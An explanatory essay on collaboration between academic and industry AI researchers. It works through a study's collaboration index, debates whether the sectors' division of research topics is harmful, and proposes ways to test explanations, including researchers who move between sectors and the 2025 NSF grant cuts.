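Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined 127,065 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category between 2021 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown, based on its authors' affiliations and email addresses. In a test on 100 papers, 93% of the classifications were correct. They then calculated a collaboration index for each month:

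collaboration index = actual share of mixed papers / share expected if authors teamed up at random

An index of 1 means that academics and company researchers work together as often as chance would predict. For the expected share, imagine drawing each author's name from a hat. If a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, the probability that a paper with *k* authors includes both is:

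1 − *a*ᵏ − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

Maganur and Kejriwal count half of every mixed paper's authors as academic. On that basis, the study's paper counts and team sizes imply that *a*, the academic share of authors, is about 0.72. For a paper with five authors, the probability of a mixed team is then 1 − 0.72⁵ − 0.28⁵ ≈ 0.80. If 20% of five-author papers are actually mixed, the index is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

The monthly index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37 and showed no lasting rise. It was so low partly because many papers had unknown affiliations, including 37% of those from 2025. The researchers checked 50 of these papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions. This raised the index to between 0.33 and 0.47, still well below 1.

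However, random teams are a very demanding standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues, students and others they already know, so two groups of universities could also score well below 1. To show that the boundary between the sectors is unusually hard to cross, we would need to compare it with others, such as those between countries or university departments.

The same data can also make collaboration look common. After the reassignment, there were 12,380 mixed papers in 2025 and only 3,911 from industry alone, so about three-quarters of papers with an industry author also had an academic one. Of papers with an academic author, 30% also had an industry one. Most academics could easily have little contact with companies even though company researchers often work with academics.

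Maganur and Kejriwal also calculated the index separately for computational linguistics, machine learning and human–computer interaction. The median was between 0.21 and 0.29 in all three, and the index rose only in human–computer interaction. They didn't test whether the topics of universities and companies are growing apart, which they leave to future research. More collaboration might bring the sectors' topics closer together, but it could also mean less research on bias, because joint papers in language model research up to 2023 mostly followed industry's topics.

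### Is the division useful or harmful?

There is a reasonable case for each sector doing the work it does best. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies and universities can examine AI in complementary ways. Companies are well placed to study how a system behaves when millions of people use it, while academics have the independence to criticise a company's whole approach. On this view, it would be wasteful for universities to try to copy OpenAI's RLHF experiments with a few GPUs, or for every company to develop its own theory of fairness.

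Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless worry that universities can no longer fulfill their role, because outsiders have less to examine as models grow and companies release less information. In a sample of 94 conference papers that introduced new models, they estimated that purely academic teams released their code about 81% of the time and purely industry teams about 49%. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that companies' influence on what researchers study, already visible in AI safety, could become normal in other fields that rely on AI.

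Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh criticise a similar division between safety and ethics, with separate groups working on alignment and fairness. Problems that involve both can then go unstudied, or each group may rediscover what the other already knows. For example, an alignment team might never test whether a toxicity filter disadvantages speakers of African American English, and a fairness team might find the problem only after the product's release.

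Strauss and colleagues see the main problem as the companies with the best data on harm having the least reason to publish it, so their proposal to open these data to outside researchers includes legal protection for companies that cooperate.

Whether the division is harmful probably depends on the subject. Universities can study interpretability on small models, or compare definitions of fairness, without a company's help. But they can't easily find out whether months of conversations with a chatbot make lonely people more isolated. If companies study this privately and fix what they find, users may still be safe, but nobody outside the companies can check. The case for sharing data is therefore strongest for harms that appear only when many people use a product over a long time.

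### What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Most existing studies compare universities and companies as they are, although the two differ in computing power, incentives and culture all at once. Studying what happens when one of these changes would be more informative. The table shows what to expect if each explanation is the main cause.

| Change | Computing power and access | Commercial incentives | Communities and funders |
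|---|---|---|---|
| Universities gain access to many more GPUs and large models | They do more RLHF and interpretability research on large models | Little change in subjects | Little change in subjects |
| Users sue a company over a particular harm | Little change in subjects | The company publishes less on that harm | Little change in subjects |
| A government stops funding research on bias | Little change in subjects | Little change in subjects | Universities do less research on bias |
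| An academic joins a company | The academic turns to subjects that need large models | The academic turns to subjects that help the company's products | The academic mostly keeps the same subject |

Researchers who change sector are especially useful because we can compare the same person's papers before and after the move. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. But subjects also go in and out of fashion, so we need to compare these people with similar researchers who stayed at universities:

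effect of moving = change among those who moved − change among those who stayed

Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of papers about fairness falls from 40% to 15% among academics who join companies, and from 40% to 30% among similar academics who stay at universities. The first drop is 25 percentage points and the second is 10, so the estimated effect of joining a company is a drop of 15 points. But if people who later join Anthropic were already writing about alignment at university, the company's focus would partly reflect whom it attracts and hires.

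The results would still need careful interpretation, because someone might change subject while at university to get a company job, and a company might stop a researcher from publishing on fairness without stopping the research. Interviewing the people who moved would help, as would studying those who return to universities. If those who return go back to their old subjects, their own interests probably hadn't changed.

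In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than 400 grants worth about $328 million, many of them at major universities, and chose them largely by subject, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* describes one affected computer scientist who was studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information.

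If public funding strongly influences what universities study, American university papers on bias and misinformation should become less common over the following years. To show this effect, they would have to decline relative to other AI research at the same universities, and relative to research on the same subjects in countries that didn't make such cuts. A fall in their number alone could have another cause, because the NSF also made about 20% fewer new grants of all kinds in the 2025 financial year.
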